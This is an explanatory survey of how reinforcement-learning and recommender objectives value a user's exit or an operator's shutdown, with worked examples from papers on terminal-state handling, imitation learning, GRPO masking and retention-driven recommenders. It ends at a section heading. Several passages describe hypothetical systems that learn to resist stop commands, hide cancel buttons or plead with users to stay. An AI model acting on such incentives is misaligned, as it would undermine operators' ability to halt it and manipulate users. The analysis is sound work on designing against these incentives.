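# How training objectives score a principal's exit, opt-out and shutdown

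## What does it mean for a training objective to score an exit?

A training objective is the quantity that a learning algorithm adjusts an AI system to increase. It is often a running total of points that depends on how long the system keeps working with someone. The total can change when a person leaves, declines an offer, switches off a feature or shuts the system down. If the system can influence whether the person does one of these things, training may teach it to prevent the act or to bring it about. Whether that incentive exists depends on details of the objective, which differ a good deal between recommender systems (software that chooses the videos, posts or products a person sees next), chat assistants and autonomous agents.

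If a viewer closes a video app after the fourth clip, a recommender scored on total minutes watched gets no minutes from a fifth. If a user says goodnight to a chatbot, the messages they would otherwise have sent are missing from an objective based on messages per day, but there is no obvious effect on one based on ratings of single replies. If a developer stops a coding agent halfway through a change to a program, the tests that would have earned the agent its reward never run.

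Halts of this last sort are common enough to measure. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on Anthropic's study of its own coding agent, Claude Code. New users interrupted the agent in about 5% of work steps and experienced users in about 9%. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. But a score that treats every stop as a failure would misjudge the 7% of cases where people had received enough help to carry on alone, and another 7% where they wanted to take the next step themselves.

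### Principals, rewards and returns

A system's principal is a person or organisation it acts for. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, uses the word for those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. These are Anthropic, the operators who build products on its models, and the users of those products. Third parties are not principals, even when their interests matter. An exit is any act by which a principal ends or narrows the interaction. A system can have several principals, and one may lose something when another exits. For example, the operator of a subscription service would usually like the user to stay.

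The rest of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from the consequences of its actions. In the standard account, which Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets out, a policy is the rule by which the system picks its next action from what it has observed so far. A reward is a number that follows an action. The return from time t is the sum of rewards from then on, with later rewards usually discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

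G(t) = r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + …

If the discount factor γ is 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts as 0.86, while if γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts. Murphy also interprets 1 − γ as the probability that the interaction ends at the next step. Under this interpretation, using an ordinary discount factor means assuming that exits come at a constant rate, whatever the system does.

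An episode is one run of interaction from start to finish. It ends in a terminal state, after which every further reward is zero by definition. Murphy gives a conversation with a chatbot as an example of an episode with no fixed length, because its length depends on both the user's responses and the chatbot's decisions.

In a game, the reward can be the points. A conversation has no points, so developers often train a reward model, a second network that predicts how people would rate a reply, and use its output as the reward. Raters' preferences between a brief farewell and one that asks the user to stay a little longer therefore affect the score.

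### Kinds of exit

Exits differ in how much of the interaction they remove:

- End of a session. The viewer closes the app or the user says goodbye, and either may be back tomorrow.
- Quitting for good. The user cancels or deletes the account. Ben-Porat, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits*, study recommenders whose dissatisfied users may depart and never come back.
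- Refusing a proposal. The principal says no to a suggested purchase, or to an agent's plan to delete some files, and the interaction goes on.
- Opting out. The principal withdraws one feature, or permission to use some data, and keeps the rest.
- Shutdown. An operator or developer stops the system itself.

The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. *Learning with Abandonment* (Johari and Schmit, 2018) counts a reader who unsubscribes from a newsletter as lost to the sender, though they may still visit the website. It also covers a "soft" form of abandonment, in which a user who has had a bad experience stays with some probability. Shutdown also has degrees. Askell and Carlsmith distinguish between preventing or halting a single action and pausing the model entirely.

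How an objective scores an exit depends as much on how the engineer defines an episode as on what the principal intends. If an episode covers one session, the training signal is the same whether a user logs off for the night or leaves forever. It differs only when the return includes rewards from later sessions.

An assistant's refusal of a request differs from a principal's exit because the system is the one that withdraws. Askell and Carlsmith allow Claude to decline to take part in a project as a conscientious objector, but if an appropriate principal tries to halt an action or pause the model, Claude should not use illegitimate means to prevent it. Training objectives also score refusals, but in those cases they score whether the system helps when it should, not whether the principal is free to leave.

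### Penalty, forgone reward, no record

The most visible way to score an exit is with an explicit penalty. For example, a designer might subtract five points when a user cancels, or add a bonus when the user returns the next day. Designers usually do this because leaving is a sign of dissatisfaction. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they want only as a means to it. People subscribe to a film service, for instance, as a means to watching good films, but a reward for the subscription itself is just as high when they stay because they could not find the cancel button.

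An exit can also cost something when nobody has written a penalty, simply because the stream of rewards stops. Johari and Schmit give a clean example. At each step a platform chooses how hard to press the user, for instance how many e-mails to send, and the user has a hidden threshold. The first time the platform goes over the threshold, the user leaves. If T is the step at which this happens, the platform maximises the expected value of

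R(0) + γ·R(1) + … + γ^(T−1)·R(T−1).

The sum ends at T with nothing subtracted, and that is enough to change which policy is best. If the threshold varies independently from step to step, a constant level of pressure that earns r per step and keeps the user with probability q is worth qr / (1 − γq). Suppose, with invented numbers, that a light mailing schedule earns 1 per step and keeps the reader with probability 0.9, while a heavy one earns 1.2 and keeps the reader with probability 0.8. Over a single step the heavy schedule earns more, 0.96 to 0.90. With γ at 0.95, the light schedule is worth about 6.2 and the heavy one 4.0. In this example the forgone reward works in the reader's favour, because the platform can keep the reader only by sending less mail.

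Some objectives do not score exits. In a contextual bandit, the system sees a context, picks an action and receives a reward, and the next context arrives independently of what the system did. Murphy's example is online advertising, where the context is the web page, the action is the choice of advertisement and the reward is a click. Ben-Porat and colleagues observe that researchers have traditionally modelled recommenders as bandits in which the policy affects the rewards but not the length of the interaction. When a user leaves such a system in disgust, the departure does not reduce the system's reward, because in the model another context arrives regardless. A discount factor of zero has much the same effect, because it gives future rewards no weight.

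An objective that doesn't score exits doesn't guarantee good treatment, because it gives a system no reason to hold a person back or to avoid driving them away. Exits can still influence which system a company keeps, even if no reward included them. For example, a company may test two versions of a recommender and keep the one with better retention (the share of users who come back within a given period).

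### Exit value and continuation value

One comparison covers all these cases. Fix a moment at which the principal might exit, and let p be the probability of exit. Let E, the exit value, be the total score that the objective credits from that moment if the exit happens. Let C, the continuation value, be the total score that the system can expect from the same moment if it does not. The expected score is then

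V = pE + (1 − p)C.

With E and C held fixed, raising p changes V at the rate E − C. A system that can influence p therefore gains by preventing the exit if C is larger than E, and by causing it if E is larger. If the two are equal, the system gains nothing by changing p.

Suppose the expected reward is C = 10 if the principal stays and E = 0 if they exit, because nothing follows an exit. An action that lowers the probability of exit, p, from 0.3 to 0.2 adds one point, so it is worth taking if it loses less than a point elsewhere. An explicit penalty of five for an exit makes E equal to −5 and raises the gain to 1.5. The incentive reverses when E is greater than C. For example, a customer-service bot might earn 1 for closing a ticket and lose 0.1 for each further message. If the customer needs four more messages before the ticket closes, C is 0.6. Closing it now gives an E of 1, so the bot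 gains by hurrying the customer to leave. If the objective does not record exits, later rewards are the same whether or not the principal exits, and E equals C.

C has to be the value of *this* principal staying, rather than the average over everyone who stayed. If a developer stops a coding agent because the work is finished, continuing would have brought very little further reward, so C is close to E. If the same developer stops it with most of the tests still to pass, the gap between C and E may be wide. E also depends on the training software, which may treat a stopped run as worth nothing from then on or as merely cut short, and that choice alone can create or remove the gap.

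Most actions change more than p. For an action that the system can vary by degrees, a, the full effect on the score is

dV/da = (E − C)·dp/da + p·dE/da + (1 − p)·dC/da.

The comparison of E with C concerns only the first term. When C exceeds E, that term rewards anything that lowers p, including a better video, a cliffhanger, a cancel button three menus deep and a disabled stop command. It does not distinguish good service from obstruction. A designer has to make that distinction another way, by limiting what the system can do or by setting E equal to C. Setting them equal also removes the reward for keeping people by serving them well, except insofar as good service raises C directly.

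In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) reach a matching condition using causal diagrams, in which arrows run from a system's decision through the variables it affects to its utility. They ask whether an agent would use its decision to control some variable X, which depends on whether controlling X is both useful and possible. They prove that a diagram with a single decision admits an incentive to control X exactly when a directed path leads from the decision to X and on to the utility. If X is the principal's exit, the first part of the path is the system's influence on p, and the second is the score's dependence on whether the exit happens.

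Their example is a recommender that is rewarded for clicks. Posts change the user's opinions, which affect what the user clicks, so the recommender has an incentive to shift those opinions. They propose rewarding it instead for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. Posts may still change the user's opinions, but the recommender is no longer rewarded for changing them.

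In the theorem, a diagram "admits" an incentive if some set of numbers on it produces one, so the incentive may be absent even when the path exists, as when E = C. Everitt and colleagues also say that their method cannot rank incentives by strength. The difference E − C does measure an incentive's size, but calculating it requires estimates of both values. Their definition also excludes side effects, so a system with no incentive concerning exits may still drive people away as a by-product of something else.

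### From the objective to the trained system

A trained system may not do what its objective rewards, and an incentive can go unexploited for a long time. Learning by trial and error strengthens only behaviour that occurs during training. A coding agent that never happens to block a stop command never gets the extra reward for doing so, and if nobody tries to stop it during training, it has nothing to block.

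Training may also give a system a goal other than reward. Alex Turner argued in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward reinforces whatever computations led to it, and that a system need not come to pursue the reward itself. The essay uses the term "reward optimizer" only for an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward. A coding agent might instead learn the goal of finishing programs. It could then resist being stopped in everyday use, even though nobody computes a reward there, because stopping would leave a program unfinished. Or it might learn a habit of obeying stop commands and obey them even where C exceeds E.

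Turner's argument concerns policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly and are common in language model training. The argument is weaker for a system that estimates the value of each option as it runs and picks the highest, because that system compares E with C when choosing its action.

Language models learn from human writing before they are trained on any reward, and that writing contains many examples of people begging others not to leave. A chatbot that pleads when a user says goodbye may have learned to do so from that writing, and observing the behaviour isn't enough to identify its source. A more informative experiment would train two copies of the same model with objectives that differ only in how they score the exit, then compare their behaviour.

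## How does the handling of an episode's end make stopping a loss?

If nothing interrupts it, an agent that earns 1 point per step with a discount factor of 0.9 has a continuation value C of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If the training software credits nothing after an exit, the exit value E is 0. An action that lowers the probability of exit by one percentage point is then worth 0.01 × (10 − 0) = 0.1 points. The designer may have intended the point per step to reward useful work, without considering exits.

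If the designer subtracts 1 point per step, perhaps to make the agent hurry, C becomes −10 while E stays at 0. The same agent then gains 0.1 points for every percentage point it adds to the probability of exit.

The two agents' rewards differ only by a constant of 2 points at every step. If all episodes last exactly T steps, adding a constant c to each reward raises every policy's return by the same amount, c(1 + γ + … + γ^(T−1)), so the ranking of policies stays the same. If episodes vary in length, the constant is added more times in longer ones. Suppose a job takes two steps, gives a reward of 5 on completion and then ends the episode. With γ at 0.9, finishing is worth 4.5 and idling forever is worth 0. Adding 1 to every reward makes finishing worth 6.4 and idling worth 10. Subtracting 3 from the original rewards makes finishing worth −1.2, so the agent would do better if someone stopped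 it before it began.

The constant would do no harm if the software kept adding it after the episode ended, because E and C would then rise by the same amount. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number is also harmless, since it changes the size of E − C but not its sign.

### Death as a reward of zero

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proved a general version of this result for AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that can learn any computable environment but that no real computer could run. At each step, AIXI assigns probabilities to what it might observe next, and these can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying, meaning that it stops receiving observations and taking actions. If the probabilities add up to 0.97, the agent gives itself a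 3% chance of dying at that step.

They prove that a reward-maximising agent values such a death exactly as it would value entering a state that it can never leave and that gives a reward of 0 at every step. The values are equal because an observation that never arrives adds nothing to the sum of rewards, and neither does a reward of 0. The agent therefore behaves as if death had a reward of 0, although no such reward is written into the model.

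Two further theorems concern an agent that knows its environment. If its rewards are never negative, it avoids any action that leads to certain immediate death, as long as some other action has a value above zero. If its rewards are all negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Shifting the rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 therefore turns death from the worst outcome into the best. Martin and colleagues conclude that the range of the rewards determines how strongly the agent is driven to preserve itself. They tentatively suggest using this as a safeguard, since an agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it became capable enough, but they concede that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk.

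An agent's incentive also depends on its estimate of how likely an exit is. AIXI learns only from its own history, in which it has always survived. Martin and colleagues show that its estimate of the risk on the path it takes falls towards zero, even when the true risk is high. It would then expect to gain little from making that path safer. It can still assign a high risk of death to actions it has never tried, because it has no evidence against that estimate. Ordinary training does not have this problem, because the learning algorithm keeps adjusting the policy after an episode ends.

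Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, question the assumption that the missing probability represents death. A hypothesis about the world may stop producing predictions, as a program does when it hangs, and they know of no strong argument that this tends to coincide with the agent's death. They suggest treating the missing probability as ignorance, so that the agent considers every way of filling in the missing predictions and values its prospects by the worst one. If rewards are never negative and can be 0, the worst case is a reward of 0 forever, which gives the same values as before.

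With other reward ranges, the two interpretations can make opposite actions optimal. In one of the paper's examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1, a risky action gives 2 but ends the interaction half the time, and each step counts half as much as the one before. If the ending is treated as death, always choosing the safe action is worth 1 and always choosing the risky one is worth 2/3. If it is treated as ignorance, the agent assumes the worst case after the ending, which is the lowest possible reward, 1, forever. The risky policy is then worth 4/3 and is the better choice. With rewards between −1 and 0, the worst case is −1 forever, so the agent no longer has a reason to seek the ending.

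Wyeth and Hutter do not argue that such pessimism is justified in general. Their broader version of AIXI lets the designer assign a utility to every history, including those that stop, and so choose explicitly how to value an ending.

### The same zero in training software

Many practical algorithms also rely on this zero. In temporal-difference learning, the system keeps an estimate V̂(s) of the expected return from each state s. After a step from s that gives reward r and leads to state s′, the algorithm moves V̂(s) towards the target r + γ·V̂(s′). When the episode ends, there is no next state to evaluate, so the usual target is r alone.

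Kobayashi (2023), in *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State…*, tested what this convention does when rewards shift up or down. In one task, balancing a simulated double pendulum normally earns positive rewards of up to about 10 per step. With those rewards, two learning algorithms reached average scores of 5,501 and 8,662 in one simulator. When Kobayashi subtracted 10 from every reward, both scored about 36 on the original scale, because letting the pendulum fall had become the quickest way to stop losing points. In a second task, where a simulated arm had to reach a target, positive rewards gave the worse results. Kobayashi remarks that such offsets should in theory leave the best policy unchanged, which is true for episodes of fixed length, but a pendulum episode can end early.

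The same thing happened on a physical robot that hung from a bar and had to learn to swing. Its reward was always negative, and a trial ended in failure if a motor drew more than 1 ampere. Under the standard convention, the robot learned to fail as fast as possible.

Kobayashi's remedy is to set the value after an ending deliberately low, whatever the sign of the rewards. With this change, the robot learned to swing without overloading its motors. A low value makes sense when an ending means failure. But if the algorithm treated an operator's stop command as the same kind of ending, the remedy would make E lower than C and teach the system to avoid being stopped.

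### Survival bias in imitation learning

In imitation learning, a system learns from demonstrations. A common method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), trains a second network to estimate the probability D that an action came from the expert rather than the learner, and the learner's reward is a function of D. One popular choice, −log(1 − D), is always positive, and another, log D, is always negative. Both rise as the learner's behaviour becomes more like the expert's, so a designer may choose between them without noticing the difference in sign.

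Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) built two small tests in *DERAIL* that show the difference. The agent can move back and forth between two states until ten steps have passed, or move to a third state that ends the episode early. Each step is worth +1 in EarlyTerm+, so the agent should keep going, and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so it should leave at once. Of three public implementations of GAIL, two matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ but did worse than random on EarlyTerm−, while the third succeeded on EarlyTerm− and failed on EarlyTerm+. An engineer choosing between these packages would also be choosing, probably without knowing it, whether the system tends to prolong its episodes or cut them short. Ordinary benchmarks can hide the problem, because a system biased towards survival scores well on any task where survival is the goal.

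Freire and colleagues also tested a method that learns a reward from comparisons between short clips of behaviour. The implementation compared clips of equal length and ignored that some actions end the episode. In these tests all such clips earn the same total reward, so the comparisons gave no information and the learned reward stayed as it was randomly initialised. Some runs reached expert level and others did no better than chance.

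Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, calculated when survival bias arises. Suppose every expert-like action earns a reward of R, every other action earns 0, and the expert's last action completes the task and ends the episode. An agent can copy the expert up to that last action, then alternate forever between a useless action and an expert-like one. It gives up R now but collects R on every second step afterward. The return from looping is at least as high as the return from finishing whenever the discount factor γ satisfies γ ≥ 1 − γ², or γ is above about 0.62. Designers usually choose values close to 1.

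They then trained agents on five grid-world tasks. In Empty and DoorKey, the agent can end an episode only by reaching the goal. In the other three, it can also end one by making a mistake: opening the wrong door in GoToDoor, opening the blue door before the red one in RedBlueDoors, or touching lava in DistShift. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
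|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always positive | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always negative | 100 | 100 | 93 | 83 | 85 |
| Constant negative, no demonstrations | 100 | 25 | 38 | 0 | 65 |
| Learned reward for the end state | 100 | 83 | 26 | 70 | 76 |
| Positive or negative | 100 | 100 | 97 | 91 | 97 |

In the third row, an agent that received the same negative reward for everything, with no information about the expert, solved Empty every time because reaching the goal was the only way to end the episode. Success on that task is therefore not evidence that an agent has learned from the expert. The method in the fourth row replaces the implicit zero reward after the episode ends with a learned one. It did poorly where episodes could end in several ways, which Jena and colleagues attribute to its failure to distinguish good endings from bad ones.

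The last row uses log D − log(1 − D), which is positive for expert-like actions and negative for others. Jena and colleagues call this a neutral reward function, and it did at least as well as the alternatives on every task. Despite the name, interrupting an agent that is imitating well still lowers its expected return, because the agent loses the positive rewards expected from continuing.

### Termination and truncation

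An episode may end because the task is over or because the experimenter has run out of time. Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Gymnasium*, describe how the software library of that name separates the two. Termination depends on the state the agent has reached, and usually marks success or failure. Truncation is a cut-off based on time, after which the agent could have carried on. The targets for the value estimate are:

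- Termination: r
- Truncation: r + γ·V̂(s′)

The second target uses bootstrapping, which replaces rewards the system did not observe with the system's own estimate. Towers and colleagues give the example of a car race. If the last lap ends in termination, the car can cross the line in a way that would make it crash a moment later, but if the lap ends in truncation, the car has to drive as though the race were continuing.

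OpenAI Gym, the library's predecessor, did not clearly separate the two kinds of ending. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues say that treating a time limit as a termination is a common mistake. They instead bootstrapped at each cut-off, and a simulated one-legged robot trained in episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps.

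Bootstrapping makes a cut-off neutral for the agent because V̂(s′) estimates the future reward it would have received by continuing. For the agent at the start of this section, V̂(s′) is 10. If the episode is truncated, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, the same as if it had continued. If the episode terminates, the target is 1. Truncation sets E equal to C, so the agent gains nothing by making the cut-off more or less likely. Utility indifference, a proposal for making agents neutral about shutdown, uses a similar compensating reward.

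The result depends on how the programmer labels a stop. Under Gymnasium's definitions, any state-dependent reason for ending an episode counts as termination. If an operator stops an agent because of what it is doing, the stop depends on the state, and a programmer who follows these definitions would set E to 0. Pardo and colleagues instead recommend bootstrapping at every ending that the environment did not cause, so a programmer who follows them has to decide whether the operator is part of the environment.

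Whether stopping is a loss also depends on the quality of the value estimate, V̂. Pardo and colleagues note that bootstrapping needs reliable predictions. If V̂ is too high in some state, an agent gains by being cut off there, because the algorithm credits it with rewards it would never have earned. If the agent's last observation already includes a stop command, and no training run ever continues past that point, the algorithm has no data on what would have followed. Evaluating the last observation before the command avoids this problem.

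However, bootstrapping at every ending would be a mistake. Kobayashi also tried this on the swinging robot, and the robot kept overloading its motors because nothing in its training penalized the overload. A designer who wants a system to avoid failures but be neutral about stop commands has to make the software treat the two kinds of ending differently.

### When only a finished task pays

Developers often train language-model agents with a single reward at the end of a task: 1 if the result passes its checks and 0 if it does not. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*, describe the usual procedure. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO) gives each attempt i an advantage

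A(i) = (R(i) − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R),

where R(i) is the attempt's reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. An attempt ends when the model declares that it has finished or when it reaches a limit on the number of turns, and the reward depends on the final state in either case.

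Suppose four of eight attempts succeed and someone interrupts one of the other four when it is 90% complete. If the interrupted attempt scores 0, its advantage is −1, the same as for an attempt that did nothing. Training then discourages all its actions equally, including those that were bringing it close to success.

Under this reward, E is 0 and C is the probability that the attempt will still succeed, which might be 0.5 at the start and 0.95 when the work is nearly done. The loss from an interruption therefore grows as the agent nears the end of the task and disappears once it submits its result.

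Ma and colleagues propose giving credit for partial progress. After each turn they rerun the task's checks and reward the change in the fraction passed, multiplied by 0.5. An attempt interrupted after passing 90% of its checks therefore scores 0.45. If only the outcome were rewarded, it would score 0, the same as an attempt that achieved nothing. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps, the partial credit raised the completion rate of the smallest of their three models to 71.5%, compared with 67.5% for the best method that rewarded only the outcome.

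Partial credit, however, does little to remove the incentive to avoid interruption. The agent keeps its 0.45 whether or not someone stops it, so that amount cancels out of the comparison between E and C. If it continues, it can still earn 1 for success and 0.05 for the remaining checks. If its chance of success is 0.95, it loses about 1.0 when interrupted, slightly more than the 0.95 it would lose under the outcome reward alone.

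Discounting adds a preference for finishing early. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) multiply the reward for a correct answer by γ^K, where K is the number of reasoning tokens (short pieces of text). If a response reaches the length limit, an automatic checker grades it as it stands, so reasoning cut off before an answer earns nothing. On a set of school mathematics problems, discounting cut one model's average response from 218 tokens to 170 and left its accuracy at 91%. Ayoub and colleagues also prove that, with a finite set of policies and γ close enough to 1, the best policy first maximises the chance of success and only then minimises length.

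With stronger discounting, the model may finish sooner but succeed less often. Ma and colleagues found that a factor of 0.95 per turn lowered completion rates by about 3, 10 and 13 percentage points for their three model sizes. For the middle-sized model, the average attempt at a hard task shrank from 31 turns to 24, and the success rate fell from 19% to 10%. These findings are compatible with those of Ayoub and colleagues, because Ayoub and colleagues chose their discount factors to preserve accuracy in training.

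Discounting changes how much an agent loses when it is interrupted, but it doesn't turn the loss into a gain. With γ at 0.95, certain success is worth 0.36 if it is 20 turns away and 0.90 if it is 2 turns away, so interruption is a loss in both cases. A fixed penalty per turn can make interruption a gain. If an agent loses 0.02 per turn and has 40 turns left with an even chance of success, C is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, and the agent gains if someone stops it. Ayoub and colleagues treat a small penalty per step as equivalent to discounting, but a large penalty can make an agent better off giving up, which discounting alone cannot do when the only reward is for success.

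### Leaving interrupted runs out

A developer could instead mask interrupted runs, which means excluding them from the update so that the model learns nothing from them directly. This looks neutral, but the arithmetic of policy-gradient methods shows that it assigns them a definite score. In the simplest version, the update is proportional to the sum over all runs of

(R(i) − b) · ∇log π(i).

Here ∇log π(i) is the change to the model that would make run i more likely, and b is a baseline, such as the average reward of the group. A masked run contributes zero to this sum, as does a run whose reward is exactly b, so masking trains the model as if every interrupted run had scored b. When the only reward comes at the end, E equals b.

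Without masking, the choice of baseline has little effect on what a model learns. Kobayashi explains that the baseline is meant to reduce noise in the updates, and that subtracting it does not change their average direction. With masking, the baseline becomes the value of being interrupted, and the model can gain or lose by influencing whether it is interrupted.

Suppose b is 0.5. Interrupting a run that has a 95% chance of success lowers its expected score by 0.45, so training favours whatever prevents the interruption. If the chance of success is only 10%, an interruption raises the expected score by 0.4, and training favours whatever provokes one. These gains and losses cancel on average if interruptions are random and b equals the runs' average chance of success. But people rarely interrupt at random. If they mostly stop agents that are doing badly, masking scores those runs as average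 rather than as failures, so a struggling agent benefits from getting itself stopped.

Whether an interruption is a loss also depends on how the developer calculates the baseline. If two of eight attempts are interrupted and three of the other six succeed, the average over the completed attempts is 0.5. If the interrupted attempts are included as zeros, the average falls to 0.375, and an attempt with average prospects loses 0.125 when someone interrupts it. The baseline also varies from task to task. On an easy task where all the completed attempts succeed, the baseline b is 1, so an interruption counts as a success.

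Bootstrapping would avoid these problems by crediting each interrupted run with its own estimated future reward instead of the group's average. This requires a value estimate at the moment of interruption, which GRPO does not produce because it only compares the final rewards of whole attempts.

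## How do recommender systems score a user who leaves?

A recommender's training episodes can end with the session or continue across visits, and this largely determines which exits reduce its reward. If episodes continue across visits, closing the app only delays the next reward, and the size of the reduction depends on how long the user stays away. Several companies have published their objectives in enough detail to compare the exit value E with the continuation value C.

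### Paying for scrolling and a quick return

FeedRec, an early example, chooses products for an endless feed in a shopping app. Zou, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems*, give it this reward:

1.0 × clicks + 0.005 × items scrolled + 0.005 × β / (time until the next visit)

The constant β sets the size of the return bonus. In the simulator that trains the system, an episode ends when the user leaves, so the system loses the reward for all the clicks and scrolling that would have followed. A user's failure to return lowers the reward much less. If β is 1, time is in days and the system collects the bonus once per visit, a user who returns tomorrow adds only 0.005 more reward than one who quits for good, the same amount as scrolling past one more item.

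Zou and colleagues also trained versions on only one part of the reward and estimated their performance from 17 days of logs from the Chinese retailer JD.com. The version rewarded only for scrolling reached an estimated 21.8 items per session and 4.9 days between visits. The version rewarded only for quick returns did better on both measures, with 23.5 items and 3.9 days. This suggests that the two goals can coincide, but the estimates come from reweighting old logs and are rough. One competing method's estimated average time between visits was 18.3 days, although the longest gap in the data was 17 days.

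### Charging for time away

The short-video app Kuaishou uses a system called RLUR, which Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, designed to bring users back sooner. It minimises

T(1) + γ·T(2) + γ²·T(3) + …

where T(i) is the time between the last request of session i and the first request of the next session. The discount factor γ is 0.95, but it applies only between sessions. Cai and colleagues wanted to keep the charge from fading away over a long session. Their choice also removes a reason to drag sessions out: with a discount of 0.95 per request, making 20 more requests before the user left would shrink the charge to 36% of its size.

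This part of the objective penalizes the time a user stays away between sessions. A session of three requests scores the same as one of three hundred if the user returns after the same interval. Quitting for good is harder to score, because T(i), the time until the user returns, can be measured only when the next session begins. Cai and colleagues give no rule for users who never return. If the system simply waits for them, it never records their departure, which is the worst outcome. For users who do return, the system divides the length of each absence by a predicted length and caps the result at 3, so any time away beyond three times the prediction adds no further penalty.

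RLUR has a second value estimate, or critic, for watch time in seconds plus the number of likes, follows, comments and shares. Ending a session lowers this estimate too, since it at least delays the next watch time. Both critics have a weight of 1. Taken literally, these weights mean that three more seconds of watching would offset the largest possible penalty for one absence, though the engineers may have rescaled the two quantities.

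In a live test, Kuaishou randomly assigned users to RLUR or to its earlier method for tuning the ranking. After about 100 days, RLUR's users opened the app 0.45% more often, the number of daily users was 0.2% higher, and next-day retention had risen by 0.053%. The test changed the learning algorithm as well as the objective, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from penalizing absence. A simulation based on Kuaishou's logs isolates part of the effect. When the objective penalized only absence, counting later sessions as well as the current one reduced the average time away from 2.001 to 1.961 days.

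### Learning the value of an abandoned page

YouTube viewers who leave a page of recommendations often move to another part of the site. *WatchLens* (2026), which describes a platform for experiments on video recommendation, distinguishes between viewers who may continue to another video, return to the main feed, or exit after a video ends. An objective that gives every departure from a page a value of zero scores a return to the feed the same as an exit.

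Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Ranking Function*, instead estimate the exit value from data. They train one network to predict R_abandon, the future satisfaction YouTube can expect from a user who leaves the page without clicking. Another predicts how much more it can expect if the user clicks a given video, R_click − R_abandon. The system then ranks each video by

p_click / (p_click + p_abandon) × (R_click − R_abandon)

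where p_click and p_abandon are the chances that the user clicks or leaves on reaching that video. In the notation used so far, R_abandon is E and R_click is C for a particular video.

The value assigned to abandonment, R_abandon, can change the ranking. Suppose users click video A with probability 0.5 and video B with probability 0.2, and abandon the page at either with probability 0.1. Let the value of a click, R_click, be 5 for A and 6 for B. If R_abandon is 0, A scores 4.2 and B scores 4.0, so A ranks first. If R_abandon is 4, A scores 0.8 and B scores 1.3, so B ranks first. Users are still more likely to click A, but a click on A adds only 1 to the value they would have brought by leaving, while a click on B adds 2.

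Wu and colleagues tested this on live traffic by setting R_abandon to zero, so that the system undervalued what users did after leaving the watch page. Satisfaction from recommendations on that page rose by 0.2%, but the overall measure of long-term satisfaction across the platform fell by 0.46%.

The model penalizes abandoning a page for something less valuable. An absence lowers the score by whatever satisfaction is missing from the training data, which covers the past few days, and there is no separate penalty for quitting YouTube. The model also assumes that the exit value, R_abandon, depends on the user and not on the videos shown, so a page so bad that it drives someone away for a month has the same exit value as a dull one.

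### Rewarding later actions in the same session

Pinterest's current system pays for what users do later in a session. The site displays images called Pins, which users can open in close-up, save or download. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, define the reward for a recommendation as

w(1) + γ·w(2) + γ²·w(3) + …

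where w(i) is the value of the user's i-th later action. Saves, downloads and screenshots have positive values, while opening a close-up and exiting are both worth 0. The sum stops at the end of the session, so an exit costs the system only the valuable actions that would have followed. Someone who saves a recipe and leaves is worth as much as someone who saves it and then scrolls for an hour without saving anything else. Neither a long absence nor quitting for good adds a cost, although the engineers chose these actions because they predict return visits, and they tune the final ranking to improve retention.

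A second reward subtracts points when a user abandons a close-up almost immediately, unless they save something or take another valuable action later in the session. The penalty is for the view, but it also lowers the score of an exit right afterwards, because the user can no longer take an action that would cancel it.

Wang and colleagues tested the rewards on about 1.5% of traffic to the home feed for three to four weeks. Rewarding later downloads and screenshots increased the number of sessions with at least one meaningful action by 0.36%, time spent by 0.10% and weekly users by 0.1%. The final version of the penalty for abandoned close-ups increased time spent by 0.35% and reduced how often users hid or reported content. The company has since extended rewards for later actions to search, related Pins and notifications, which users can switch off.

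Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026), in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval…*, trained a music recommender on a similar principle. The reward for each track is 1 if the listener likes it, plus 0.1 times the share of the track they hear, with a discount factor of 0.9. If a listener plays every track to the end forever but never likes one, the total discounted reward is 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1, the same as for a single like.

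An episode here is a run of consecutive recommended tracks, so it ends when listeners search for a song of their own as well as when they close the app. The objective gives both exits a value of zero and does not penalize later absence. In offline tests, the estimated return per session was 0.631, compared with 0.618 for a model trained to predict tracks that people liked or finished. These estimates come from a simulated listener that predicts likes and listening but not departures, so the tests provide little evidence about whether the system would prolong sessions.

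### Ending a session and staying away

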